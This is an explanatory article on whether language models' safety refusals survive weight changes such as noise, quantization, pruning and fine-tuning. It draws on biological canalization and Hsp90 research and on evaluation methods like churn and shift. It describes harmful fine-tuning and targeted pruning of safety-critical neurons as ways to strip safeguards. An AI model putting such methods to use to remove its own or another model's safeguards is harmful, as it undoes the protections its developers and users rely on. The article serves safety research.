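# Can training make a language model's aligned behaviour survive changes to its weights?

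## Aligned behaviour and the changes that weights undergo

A machine-learning model's alignment is robust to weight changes to the extent that the model still behaves as its developers intended after someone alters its weights, the numbers that define it. This robustness matters most for large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, because developers usually give these models their intended behaviour late in training and other people then change them further. Biologists study a comparable property called canalization, in which development reaches the same outcome despite genetic or environmental disturbance.

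### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It does this with a neural network, in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has about 379 billion weights, which fill 758 gigabytes. Two models of the same design differ only in their weights, so editing a model's weights changes its behaviour.

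The loss is a number that measures how badly a model is doing. For next-token prediction, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave that token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69. The training algorithm works out which direction to nudge each weight to lower the loss, makes all these small changes at once, and repeats.

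Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the weights produced by the last. In pretraining, the largest *K2-Horizon* model learned to predict 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. This stage takes most of the computation and gives the model most of its knowledge. In midtraining, the model continued learning to predict text, using about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated data. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. For this model, it took 13.3 days and combined reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely, with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations. More generally, fine-tuning means any further training from existing weights, usually on a much smaller and narrower dataset.

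Safety training is normally part of post-training. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a stage of relatively small but targeted weight adjustments. Making such small adjustments takes little compute, but it may also mean that another small adjustment, made later by someone else for another purpose, could undo the safety training.

### Why released weights rarely stay as they were

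Such later adjustments are routine. A model is *open-weight* if anyone can download its weights, and people do so largely to change them. Alibaba says its more than 460 open Qwen models have led to more than 300,000 derivatives (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its own site, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day over the first seven months of 2026, according to a passage from its report that Constellation Research quotes. People also modify less famous models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 derivatives of a single IBM model. The study covers fine-tuned and quantized copies, small add-on modules called adapters, and merges of several models.

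Compression is growing especially fast. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that, among the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, quantized ones, which store their weights at lower precision, rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. They also describe a new layer of intermediaries, organisations that don't train base models but repackage, quantize and adapt other people's. A user who downloads a well-known model may therefore be running a version that its original developer never tested. Nobody can recall open weights after release, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

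The weights of closed models can change too. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through a paid service without giving them the weights, and a developer may compress a model before serving it. Unlike with open models, the company still controls the process and can test the result.

### Aligned dispositions and refusals

An *aligned disposition* is a stable tendency to act as intended across many situations. For example, a model with this disposition tells the user when a task has failed, stays within the limits on what it may access or change as an agent, and gives honest advice even when the user would prefer flattery. *Refusal behaviour* is the narrower habit of declining harmful requests. Most of the evidence on durability concerns refusal, which is easy to test. Researchers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and measure the share it complies with, called the attack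 success rate (ASR), where lower is safer.

Liu and colleagues define safety alignment broadly, as producing outputs consistent with human values and safety constraints, but measure it as attack success rate on one collection of harmful requests, HarmBench, using three scoring methods. In *TamperBench*, a test suite for modified open-weight models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) state that they restrict their evaluation to refusal, and they note that other safeguards exist, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start.

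Even a measure as narrow as the attack success rate (ASR) can mislead. Liu and colleagues compressed the weights and intermediate values of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model, to 4 bits. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, jumped from 7.6 to more than 3,200, so it could barely produce language. A classifier that looks for harmful content gave an ASR of 0%, while a method that checks only whether the answer opens with a standard refusal phrase gave 100%. Both scores resulted from the model being broken, and neither shows how safe it was.

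Refusal is still worth measuring, since a model that loses it has lost something its developers intended. But a refusal test would not show whether the model is still honest, because a model could keep refusing while becoming less honest, or stop refusing and remain honest.

### Five kinds of weight change

A *weight perturbation* is any change to a trained model's parameters. If the weights are pictured as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, a perturbation moves that point some distance in some direction. Its effect depends heavily on how that direction arises.

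Random noise changes weights in no preferred direction. Researchers add a small random number to every weight as a controlled test, and hardware faults can occasionally disturb weights too. Few people would add noise to a model they meant to use, so it mostly stands in for gentler or messier changes.

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of permitted values, so that the model needs less memory and computation. The developer may do it before release (*K2-Horizon* came with 23 quantized builds), or an intermediary may do it afterwards. The direction of the change is structured, because the weights and the rounding rule together determine every error, but nobody selects the errors for their effect on behaviour. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, Liu and colleagues found that rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the attack success rate from 10.7% to 21.0%, as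 measured by HarmBench's own classifier. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found little change in a recent model, which refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at 16-bit precision and 88.5% in a 4-bit format. The models, formats and tests all differ, so neither result shows what quantization does in general.

Engineers prune a model to make it smaller or faster, removing some of its weights, usually by setting them to zero. A scoring rule decides which weights are expendable, so here too the direction of the weight change is normally structured. Safety behaviour may depend on very few components, and *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes how pruning a small number of safety-critical neurons can substantially undermine it. An attacker could choose the direction of the change by looking for those neurons, which an engineer would prune only by accident.

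In benign fine-tuning, a downstream developer trains a model further on harmless data to improve its performance on an ordinary task, such as a company's customer service. The task data determine how the weights change, without regard to safety. When this weakens safeguards as a side effect, Hossain and colleagues call it accidental tampering.

Harmful fine-tuning uses the same training methods to remove a model's safeguards, so the direction of the weight changes is chosen. With open weights, an attacker can also try many variants and keep whichever works best, so Hossain and colleagues judge a model by the most damaging result they can find rather than by the average. *Tamper resistance* is how well safeguards survive such deliberate modification.

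These changes often occur together. For example, a hobbyist may fine-tune a model that an intermediary has already quantized, and testing each change separately would not cover the combination.

### Robustness as a property of the surroundings

An ordinary safety test examines a model at one point in weight space, the point where training stopped. Robustness depends on what lies around it. Write θ for the complete list of weights and f(θ) for the loss on safe behaviour, for example the average negative log-probability that the model gives to safe answers. Let v be a list of random numbers, one per weight, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ set the size of the disturbance. Liu and colleagues define the *robustness gap* as

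Rob(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

where E means the average over many draws of v. The recipe is to disturb the weights, measure the loss, average over many disturbances and subtract the undisturbed loss. Despite the name, a larger value means a *less* robust model. The gap also measures change and not level: a model that is equally unsafe everywhere has a gap of zero. Anyone comparing two models needs both f(θ) and Rob(θ).

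Quantization rounds the weights to one new point, so no averaging is needed. The corresponding gap is the loss at the rounded weights minus the loss at the original weights. Liu and colleagues compute this gap layer by layer to find the parts of a model where rounding harms safety most.

When the noise is small, a standard approximation shows what the gap depends on. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, derive it by expanding the loss around θ. The first term of the expansion is the slope of the loss times the disturbance. It averages to zero, since random noise points downhill as often as uphill. The next term involves curvature and does not cancel. With σ for the standard deviation of the noise on each weight (the same quantity as ρ above), what remains is

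Rob(θ) ≈ ½σ² · tr(H)

The curvature matrix H, also called the Hessian, has one row and one column for every weight. Its entries measure how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. A weight's diagonal entry is large if the loss curves sharply upwards when that weight alone moves, and close to zero if the loss stays flat or changes at a constant rate. The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries. According to *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), the trace is almost always positive during training, so random noise in the weights usually raises the loss on average. A solution with low loss and little curvature around it is called a *flat minimum*.

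Zhang and colleagues illustrate the point with a toy problem, simplified here to two weights. The model multiplies its input by y and then by z, and should return the input unchanged. Its loss is ½(yz − 1)², which is zero whenever yz = 1, and the trace at any such solution is y² + z². Model A has weights of about 3.15 and 0.317, and a trace of about 10. Model B has weights of about 31.6 and 0.0316, and a trace of about 1,000. Both models return every input unchanged, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them.

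Adding noise with σ = 0.05 to each weight raises model A's expected loss by ½ × 0.0025 × 10 = 0.0125 and model B's by ½ × 0.0025 × 1,000 = 1.25. For an input of 1, model A's output is then typically off by about 0.16 and model B's by about 1.6, which is larger than the correct answer.

Model B is fragile because the noise is larger than its second weight, and the first weight then multiplies the error by about thirty. The trace predicts fragility only for a stated kind of noise, because rescaling the weights can change the curvature without changing the loss, as *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out. Models A and B are rescaled copies of each other, so noise proportional to each weight, say 5%, would have raised the loss of both by the same small amount, about 0.0025.

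Behaviour can also change abruptly while loss changes smoothly. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) found that aligned models stay safe throughout a region around their weights and then lose their safety almost all at once outside it, a pattern it calls a safety basin. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found a similar shape in scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, whereas measures based on likelihood changed smoothly. The quadratic formula describes the smooth change in loss, so it can show that the loss on safe answers is gradually rising but not the point at which the model starts to comply. Because the formula averages over random directions, it can also miss rare directions in which the loss rises steeply.

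### Stating the question

The question "Is this model's safety robust?" is too vague to answer without specifying the behaviour, the type and size of the weight change, and the trade-offs involved.

The sizes of different kinds of weight change are hard to compare because each has its own unit. Noise is measured by its standard deviation, quantization by the number of bits, pruning by the share of weights removed, and fine-tuning by the amount of further training. Chen and colleagues partly solve this by rescaling a fine-tuning change to the same length as a random one, so they can compare directions at equal distance. Changes can also be compared by how much general ability they destroy. Under the strongest weight noise in their main test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues saw the attack success rate, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, rise from 10.7% to 16.7%, but perplexity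 also rose from 8.3 to 20.8. Few people would deploy such a degraded model, so a smaller loss of safety in a model that still works well might matter more.

Robust training requires extra computation, and it may reduce the model's abilities or make it refuse harmless requests. ASR alone doesn't reveal these needless refusals, since a model that declined everything would look very durable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore also reports compliance with harmless requests, which was 81.5% at 16-bit precision and 82.1% in the 4-bit format. A model trained to resist unwanted changes may also resist useful ones.

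With these blanks filled in, a claim might read: "After 4-bit quantization of its weights, the model's attack success rate on HarmBench stays within two percentage points of the original, and the training that achieved this lowered neither its general test scores nor its compliance with harmless requests by more than one point." Someone else could check this claim, but it wouldn't cover the model's honesty, or its refusals after a customer fine-tunes it.

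## Canalization and hidden variation in biology

In 1942, the British biologist Conrad Hal Waddington introduced the term *canalization* for development that leads to "one definite end-result" even when conditions vary a little along the way. For example, almost every wild fruit fly has the same pattern of wing veins, although the flies differ in their genes and grow up at different temperatures. Under canalization, many genetic make-ups (genotypes) and many environments lead to the same observable features (phenotype).

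Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a hillside with branching valleys. The ball's position stands for the state of the developing organism, and each valley leads to one outcome, such as a normal wing. If a small push moves the ball up the side of its valley, it rolls back to the valley floor, but a push over the ridge sends it into another valley.

The picture suggests tolerance up to a limit and abrupt change beyond it. Face development in mice follows this pattern, with the face keeping its normal shape as long as the gene Fgf8 is at least about 40% as active as usual. The safety basin around an aligned language model's weights follows a similar pattern, but this doesn't show that the causes are alike.

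### Genetic and environmental canalization

Waddington's definition covers stability despite genetic differences (genetic canalization) and despite environmental differences (environmental canalization). An organism can have one without the other. For example, a fly might grow the same wing at 18 °C and 25 °C but lose a vein to a single mutation.

Evidence of robustness to the environment is weak evidence of robustness to mutations, and vice versa. Masel (2013) points out in *Q&A*, an explainer on hidden genetic variation, that organisms often become more variable when they lack a particular gene. This shows that the gene protected development against small accidents of the environment, but not that it protected against mutations.

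### Waddington's heat-shock experiment

Waddington also suggested in 1942 that selection could turn a response to an unusual environment into a trait that appears in the normal one. *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (Waddington, 1953) tested this on a wild strain of fruit fly from Edinburgh. Waddington heated pupae, the stage between larva and adult, to 40 °C for four hours. Of the resulting adults, 33.8% were what he called crossveinless, meaning that the posterior crossvein, a short vein in the wing, had a gap or was missing. No crossveinless flies appeared in the strain under normal conditions.

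He then bred an upward line only from crossveinless flies and a downward line only from flies with normal wings. He gave each new generation the heat shock and selected parents in the same way. From generation 5 he treated pupae only at the age when the shock worked best, which helped to raise the response in both lines. By generation 20, 97.6% of the upward line responded to the shock. In the downward line, the response rate fell to 6.7% in generation 16, then climbed to 27% before falling again. Waddington had no good explanation for the rise.

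In every generation Waddington also reared some of the upward line without heat. A few crossveinless flies first appeared among them in generation 14, and by generation 16 they made up 1–2% of the untreated flies. He bred from these flies and obtained four lines in which 67% to 95% were crossveinless at 25 °C without heat shock. He named the process *genetic assimilation*.

The result looks like the inheritance of an acquired trait, but Waddington explained it by ordinary selection. Selection changed the response quickly, so the original flies must already have differed in genes that affected it. His crosses also showed that many genes contributed. If the heat had created all the variants of these genes, it would have had to cause many separate mutations, each in many flies at once. *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* quotes a passage in which Waddington says that later attempts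 to repeat the process failed in inbred lines, whose members have nearly identical genes.

In 2017, Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues repeated the experiments with modern sequencing and found that new mutations could also drive the effect, according to the genetics blog Genes to Genomes. These mutations included small deletions and insertions by transposons, stretches of DNA that can move around the genome.

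A simpler model, with only a threshold, can explain the results without assuming, as Waddington did, that selection had dug a new valley. Suppose each fly has a score that adds up the effects of many genes. The scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the vein breaks if the score exceeds 3.6 at normal temperatures or 0.42 after a heat shock. About 34% of flies have a broken vein after a heat shock, and fewer than 2 in 10,000 have one without it. If selection raises the average score by 1.45, those figures rise to about 85% and 1.6%.

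These figures resemble those for Waddington's starting population and his generation 16. The thresholds could be set freely, so the match is not evidence for the model. The model does show that assimilation can occur without any increase in canalization. Waddington regarded the threshold account as a simplified version of his own.

### Hsp90 as a store of variation

The flies in Waddington's original strain carried genetic differences that had no visible effect until he heated the flies. Biologists call these differences *cryptic variation*. In 1998 Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist connected cryptic variation with Hsp90, a chaperone protein that helps other proteins fold and stay in working shape. Many of those other proteins carry signals during development. Under stress, damaged proteins occupy much of the available Hsp90.

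Rutherford and Lindquist studied fruit flies whose Hsp90 was impaired by a mutation or a drug. Siegal and Masel (2012), in *Hsp90 depletion goes wild*, put the mutant flies' Hsp90 at roughly half the usual dose.

The abnormalities affected nearly every part of the adult body, including eyes, wings and legs. Which ones appeared depended on the strain's other genes. When the researchers bred from abnormal flies, the traits soon persisted in descendants with normal Hsp90. This was another case of genetic assimilation, with a defect in a known protein taking the place of the heat shock.

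They interpreted this to mean that Hsp90 *buffers* (suppresses the effects of) genetic differences, so mutations can accumulate unseen until stress exposes them all at once. They called Hsp90 a *capacitor*, after the electrical component that stores and releases charge. In UChicago Medicine's *First molecular mechanism for promoting evolutionary change* (1998), Lindquist presented this as explaining how organisms that have long stayed the same can evolve new traits.

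In yeast, for example, a protein called Sup35 helps the cell stop building a protein when it reaches a stop signal in the gene. When Sup35 clumps together, the cell sometimes reads past the signal and adds extra material to the protein. Masel explains that differences in the DNA beyond the signal had little effect until the clumping began.

In 2010 another group found that severe loss of Hsp90 lets transposons move, and they traced one fly abnormality to a new mutation caused by this movement. Siegal and Masel reply that moving transposons seems to require a much larger loss of Hsp90 than the halving in the 1998 experiments. They add that for Hsp90 to act as a capacitor in nature, its loss must last long enough for assimilation and be reversible afterwards, and some of the exposed traits must be useful. Many of the fly abnormalities were plainly harmful.

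### Small eyes in flour beetles

In *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025) looked for a useful trait in the red flour beetle. They injected male pupae with RNA that suppresses the main gene for HSP90 and mated the adults with untreated females. Many of the offspring had deformed legs, which their own offspring did not inherit. But of 757 adult grandchildren, 32 (4.2%) had unusually small eyes, a trait nobody had seen in this population before.

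All 32 small-eyed beetles came from two of the 15 families, where they made up 25.5% and 29.4% of the beetles. These rates are close to the one in four expected when both parents carry one copy of a recessive gene variant, which shows only in individuals with two copies. A drug that blocks HSP90 produced the same trait in 39 of 764 offspring (5.1%), and in about 1% or fewer of the beetles in two repeats.

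The small eyes had 44% of the normal area and about 75% fewer facets. They persisted for generations in beetles with normal HSP90 activity. When the team crossed small-eyed beetles from the RNA and drug experiments, all the offspring had small eyes, so both treatments had probably exposed the same variant. Sequencing implicated a region around *atonal*, a gene involved in eye development, and suppressing *atonal* produced the same small eyes.

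To measure the effect on reproduction, the researchers compared small-eyed and normal-eyed siblings. Under constant light, small-eyed pairs had 24.3 offspring on average and normal-eyed pairs had 18.3. Under an ordinary cycle of light and dark, the averages were 21.0 and 20.4, which is not a significant difference.

This is good evidence that impairing HSP90 can expose a hidden variant that is useful in some environment. But the evidence comes from one variant in one laboratory population, and the effect may not be purely genetic, since drugs that alter the packaging of DNA restored normal eyes in some offspring. The experiment also did not measure whether HSP90 makes beetles more robust to mutations in general.

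### Why exposed variation does not prove lost robustness

Removing Hsp90 exposes hidden variation, but Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* that this does not prove Hsp90 was making the organism robust. Hsp90 also *potentiates* some mutations, which means that they have an effect only, or mainly, when it is working. Removing Hsp90 therefore exposes some mutations and hides others. Whether it adds robustness overall depends on the balance between these two kinds among new mutations.

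Natural populations are a misleading guide to how many mutations Hsp90 hides and how many it potentiates, because selection has already acted on them. For example, Hsp90 might hide the effects of 100 new mutations and potentiate those of another 100. Selection cannot act on the hidden mutations, but it might eliminate 90 of the visible ones. If Hsp90 then failed, the effects of 100 mutations would appear and those of only 10 would disappear. Hsp90 would seem to hide far more mutations than it exposes, although the numbers were equal before selection.

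To remove this bias, Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues studied yeast mutations that had undergone very little selection. Earlier researchers had grown 94 lines from one ancestor, repeatedly restarting each from a single, randomly chosen colony so that even slow-growing mutants could survive. Over roughly 2,000 generations, each line accumulated about four single-letter DNA mutations, along with changes in repetitive DNA. Geiler-Samerotte's team grew the lines with and without a drug that inhibits Hsp90, photographed the cells and summarised their shapes in 29 measures.

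Inhibiting Hsp90 with a drug significantly reduced the differences between the yeast lines in 7 of the 29 measures and significantly increased them in none. If Hsp90 protected yeast from new mutations, the differences should have grown. The drug did tend to increase differences in four collections of yeast from natural environments and brewing, which had undergone selection. It tended to reduce them among 78 offspring of a cross between two distant strains. These offspring carried old mutations in new combinations that had never been exposed to selection.

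Most of the drug's effect was to change the order of the lines, so that a line with an unusually high value on some measure might have a low one after treatment. This is neither buffering nor potentiation, so Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich (2016), in *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map*, prefer to call Hsp90 a "global modifier", a gene that changes the effects of many others in various ways.

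The yeast experiment measured only cell shape in one species, so Hsp90 could still protect other traits in other species. But the result undermines the inference, in any species, that robustness has been lost when hidden variation appears. It doesn't cast doubt on the existence of cryptic variation, which Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues accept is common in nature and may help populations adapt. The broader idea that proteins buffer mutations also remains current. *These 'master' proteins protect us from deadly mutations* (Ball, 2026) describes a family of proteins that mask the harmful effects of mutations.

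### Survival of the flattest

Robustness can evolve without a special buffering protein if mutations are frequent enough. In *Evolution of mutational robustness*, Wilke and Adami (2003) explain this with two strains of an asexual organism in which every mutation is either harmless or lethal. One mutation in ten is harmless in strain A, and one in five in strain B. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55% of A's offspring survive and 60% of B's. Strain B therefore grows about 9% faster, even though individuals in both strains reproduce at the same speed.

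Now suppose that A reproduces 1.5 times as fast as B, and let u be the share of offspring with a mutation. Strain A wins as long as

1.5 × (1 − 0.9u) > 1 − 0.8u

which holds for u below about 0.91. Above that, the slower but more robust strain wins.

*Digital organisms*, computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for resources, show the same reversal. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), researchers let each of 40 ancestors evolve in two environments that were identical except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the organism from the low-mutation environment evolved to copy itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made the organisms in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the faster organism won at low mutation rates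 but lost at high ones. Wilke and Adami add that in two of the pairs, the organism that lost at high rates could copy itself more than ten times as fast as the winner when there were no mutations.

The usual picture is a landscape in which height represents reproductive success. The fast organisms sat on high, narrow peaks, where most mutations sharply reduced that success, while the slow ones sat on lower, flatter peaks, where most mutants did almost as well as their parents. This is why the effect is called "survival of the flattest". Wilke and Adami did not know exactly what made some programs robust, but they pointed to redundancy and the loss of highly optimised functions. They also acknowledged in 2003 that nobody had clearly demonstrated the effect in real viruses.

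A flat fitness peak corresponds to a flat minimum in a neural network's loss, because selection favours high fitness while training minimizes loss. The formula for the effect of weight noise shows that increasing the noise can similarly reverse which solution is better. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a Hessian trace of 1,000, and a flatter one has a loss of 0.20 and a trace of 100. With noise of standard deviation 0.01 on each weight, their expected losses are about 0.15 and 0.205, so the sharper solution is still better. With noise of 0.02, they are about 0.30 and 0.22, so the flatter one is better.

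### From organisms to language models

The biological terms translate to language models roughly as follows.

| Biology | Language model |
|---|---|
| Genotype | The weights |
| Phenotype | Behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request |
| Mutation | A weight perturbation |
| Environment | The prompt and other input |
| Selection | Training, and the developer's choice of which version to release |
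| Development | Training, or the computation that turns weights and input into behaviour |
| Genetic canalization | The same behaviour despite changed weights |
| Environmental canalization | The same behaviour despite changed prompts |
| Cryptic variation | Differences between models that ordinary tests don't reveal |

Training appears twice because it changes the weights according to how well the model performs, as selection does, and builds a working system in stages from a simple starting point, as development does. If we treat training as development, the training recipe would be the genotype, and canalization would mean that slightly different training runs produce models that behave alike. The comparison with selection, in which the weights are the genotype, is the relevant one for making behaviour survive later weight changes.

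The distinction between genetic and environmental canalization applies well to language models. A model that refuses a hundred wordings of a harmful request has shown robustness to changes in its input, but it may still comply after a small change to its weights.

The Hsp90 debate also suggests a way that tests of language models can mislead. Suppose a researcher collects requests that a model refuses, perturbs the weights and counts how many the model now answers. The count can only go up, because the researcher has left out every request that the model originally answered. Even a change that made as many answers safer as it made unsafe would look purely harmful. A fairer test uses a set of requests fixed in advance and counts changes in both directions. Developers create a similar bias when they discard versions that fail their safety tests, because the remaining faults are mostly ones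 that those tests miss.

*The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017) studies canalization in neural networks, but in a very different setting from language models. It examines Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like. A small neural network generates each picture by turning each pixel's position into a colour. The network is the picture's genome, and mutations randomly change its weights and occasionally add connections or units.

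Huizinga and colleagues use *canalization* to mean that some kinds of change become unlikely, which leaves others more likely. This is more selective than general stability. In biology, for example, a mutation that affects leg length usually changes both legs rather than one. They found that some Picbreeder networks had acquired this property, so that a single mutation could alter one meaningful part of a picture. Networks with a more modular and hierarchical organisation also tended to have more published descendants. This shows that a form of canalization can arise in a neural network's weights, but these were small networks that people bred by selection, with no overall goal.

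No published study appears to test canalization theory on aligned language models. The translation above is therefore an interpretation. It can suggest experiments, but the biological findings are not evidence about what a language model will do.

### Where the comparison fails

Cryptic variation consists of differences between individuals, and selection can assimilate a trait only by acting on those differences. A single model, unlike a population, has only one set of weights and so has no such differences. It may contain a behaviour that appears only after further training, but that would be a stored disposition of one model, and we would need separate evidence that it exists. The many derivatives of an open-weight model look more like a population, but their success or failure does not change the original model's weights.

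Gradient descent, the usual training method, also differs from evolution in that it makes every change to reduce the loss, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help and selection filters them afterwards. The digital organisms became robust because random mutations kept affecting their descendants as they evolved. Ordinary safety training makes no such random changes to the weights, so there is no reason to expect it to produce the same robustness unless developers add disturbances or penalise sharp curvature.

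The most serious difference for safety is that a model can be attacked deliberately. Canalized wings and populations on flat fitness peaks evolved under random mutations, without an attacker looking for their weaknesses, so they are robust only on average. If 99% of possible mutations are harmless, a random one does damage only once in a hundred times, but an attacker who can search for the remaining 1% can do damage every time. Harmful fine-tuning is a search of this kind, because it calculates which changes to the weights will weaken the safeguards.

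## Measuring safety behaviour under noise, quantization and pruning

Researchers measure how well safety behaviour survives weight changes by comparing a model with altered copies of itself. They choose the behaviour, prompts and scoring rule before altering the weights by increasing amounts, for example by adding noise at several strengths or quantizing them to 8, 4 and 3 bits. Every copy answers the same prompts and takes the same tests of general ability. The researchers then repeat the test with different random seeds, which determine the noise the computer adds and the words the model samples.

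### Telling a real change from chance

Repeated runs matter because even an unaltered model may refuse a harmful prompt on one run and comply on another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. For between 18% and 28% of the prompts, a model refused under some combinations and complied under others. In *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), the share of safe answers to 100 prompts had a standard deviation of up to 4.8 percentage points across seeds.

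Testing on a small set of prompts adds sampling error. If a model complies with 10% of all harmful requests, the rate measured on a random sample of 100 is typically off by about 3 percentage points. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable scoring sometimes make it impossible to compare defences fairly.

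Tiny weight changes alter many of a model's answers even when it always picks its most probable next token, which removes sampling randomness. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) made 8-bit copies of three small models. Their predictions of ordinary text hardly changed, but an automatic judge's verdict changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts. The changes went in both directions, and no model became significantly more or less harmful overall.

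A count of changed answers is therefore weak evidence that a model has become less safe. Suppose that b of n prompts go from a safe answer to a harmful one and c go the other way. Then

churn = (b + c) / n

shift = (b − c) / n

Churn measures instability as the share of answers that switch between safe and harmful in either direction, and shift measures the net change in safety. In one of Kaya's 4-bit tests, 68 of 562 answers became harmful and 33 became safe, giving a churn of 18% and a shift of 6.2 percentage points towards harm. Kaya recommends reporting the shift and comparing it with that of an 8-bit copy, which serves as a baseline because 8-bit quantization should have little effect.

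### Llama-3-8B-Instruct under increasing disturbance

Liu and colleagues disturbed Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several ways before trying to make it more robust. The table gives the model's perplexity, average accuracy on 11 general tests, and attack success rate (ASR) by three scoring methods. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes while processing text.

| Change | Perplexity | General accuracy | ASR, HarmBench classifier | ASR, Llama Guard 3 | ASR, refusal phrases |
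|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Strongest activation noise | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

Every change raised the model's attack success rate (ASR) on every measure, but the measures diverged as the model deteriorated. When activation noise increased from its second-strongest level to its strongest, the HarmBench ASR fell from 25.7% to 23.3%, while the ASR from Llama Guard, a Meta model that flags unsafe content, rose from 37.3% to 62.7%, possibly because garbled text can sound unsafe without carrying out the request. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the strongest weight noise lowered the HarmBench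 ASR from 29.7% to 24.9% but raised the Llama Guard ASR from 30.7% to 39.0%, so whether the noise appears to have made this model safer depends on the scorer.

The noise levels are hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe the weight noise as "absolute" Gaussian noise of scale σ, without giving a unit. The scale can't be in the same units as the weights. Most weights in such a model are well below 0.1 in size, so noise of size 1 would overwhelm them, but perplexity rose only from 8.3 to 10.4. The scale also appears to change within the paper. For two versions of Qwen2-7B-Instruct with the same perplexity before any noise (7.64), noise labelled σ = 2 gives a perplexity of 22.5 in one set of results and 12.4 in another. The Llama figures show that more noise does more damage, but not how much noise the model can tolerate.

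In a 2026 preprint, Badkur and Dak studied how much the outcome depends on the particular noise. They added Gaussian noise to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, matrix by matrix, and repeated the test with different seeds. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 67.6% for refusal and less than 13% for capabilities. Testing one noisy copy may therefore be a poor way to predict how another will respond to harmful requests.

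Dividing by a small average inflates the coefficient of variation, so the gap may look larger than it is. A standard deviation of 7 points is 70% of an average of 10% but only 9% of an average of 80%. Still, one would expect high variance near the edge of a safety basin, where some random steps leave the basin and others of the same length don't.

Noise also damaged some capabilities more than others. At σ = 0.2, the model retained 82.2% of its performance at following checkable instructions but only 45.1% at school mathematics problems. Badkur and Dak also found that the scoring method can matter more than the capability being tested. With strong noise in one attention layer, the model retained 47.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when they compared the probabilities it gave to the options. When it had to write its answer, that fell to 4.4%, and 93.1% of its replies contained no answer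 that the scoring program could find. A model could therefore pass a general-ability test based on probabilities even if it can no longer hold a conversation.

### Quantization

The basic operation in quantization, as Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, set it out, is

Q(w) = s · round((w − z) / s) + z

where s is the spacing between permitted values and z is an offset. With s = 0.1 and z = 0, a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.3, an error of −0.03. Four bits allow 16 values. A group of weights, often 64 of them, usually shares one spacing, so a single large weight in the group forces coarser steps on all the others. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ reduce the damage by using sample text to keep each layer's output close to the original. None of this tells the method which outputs matter for safety.

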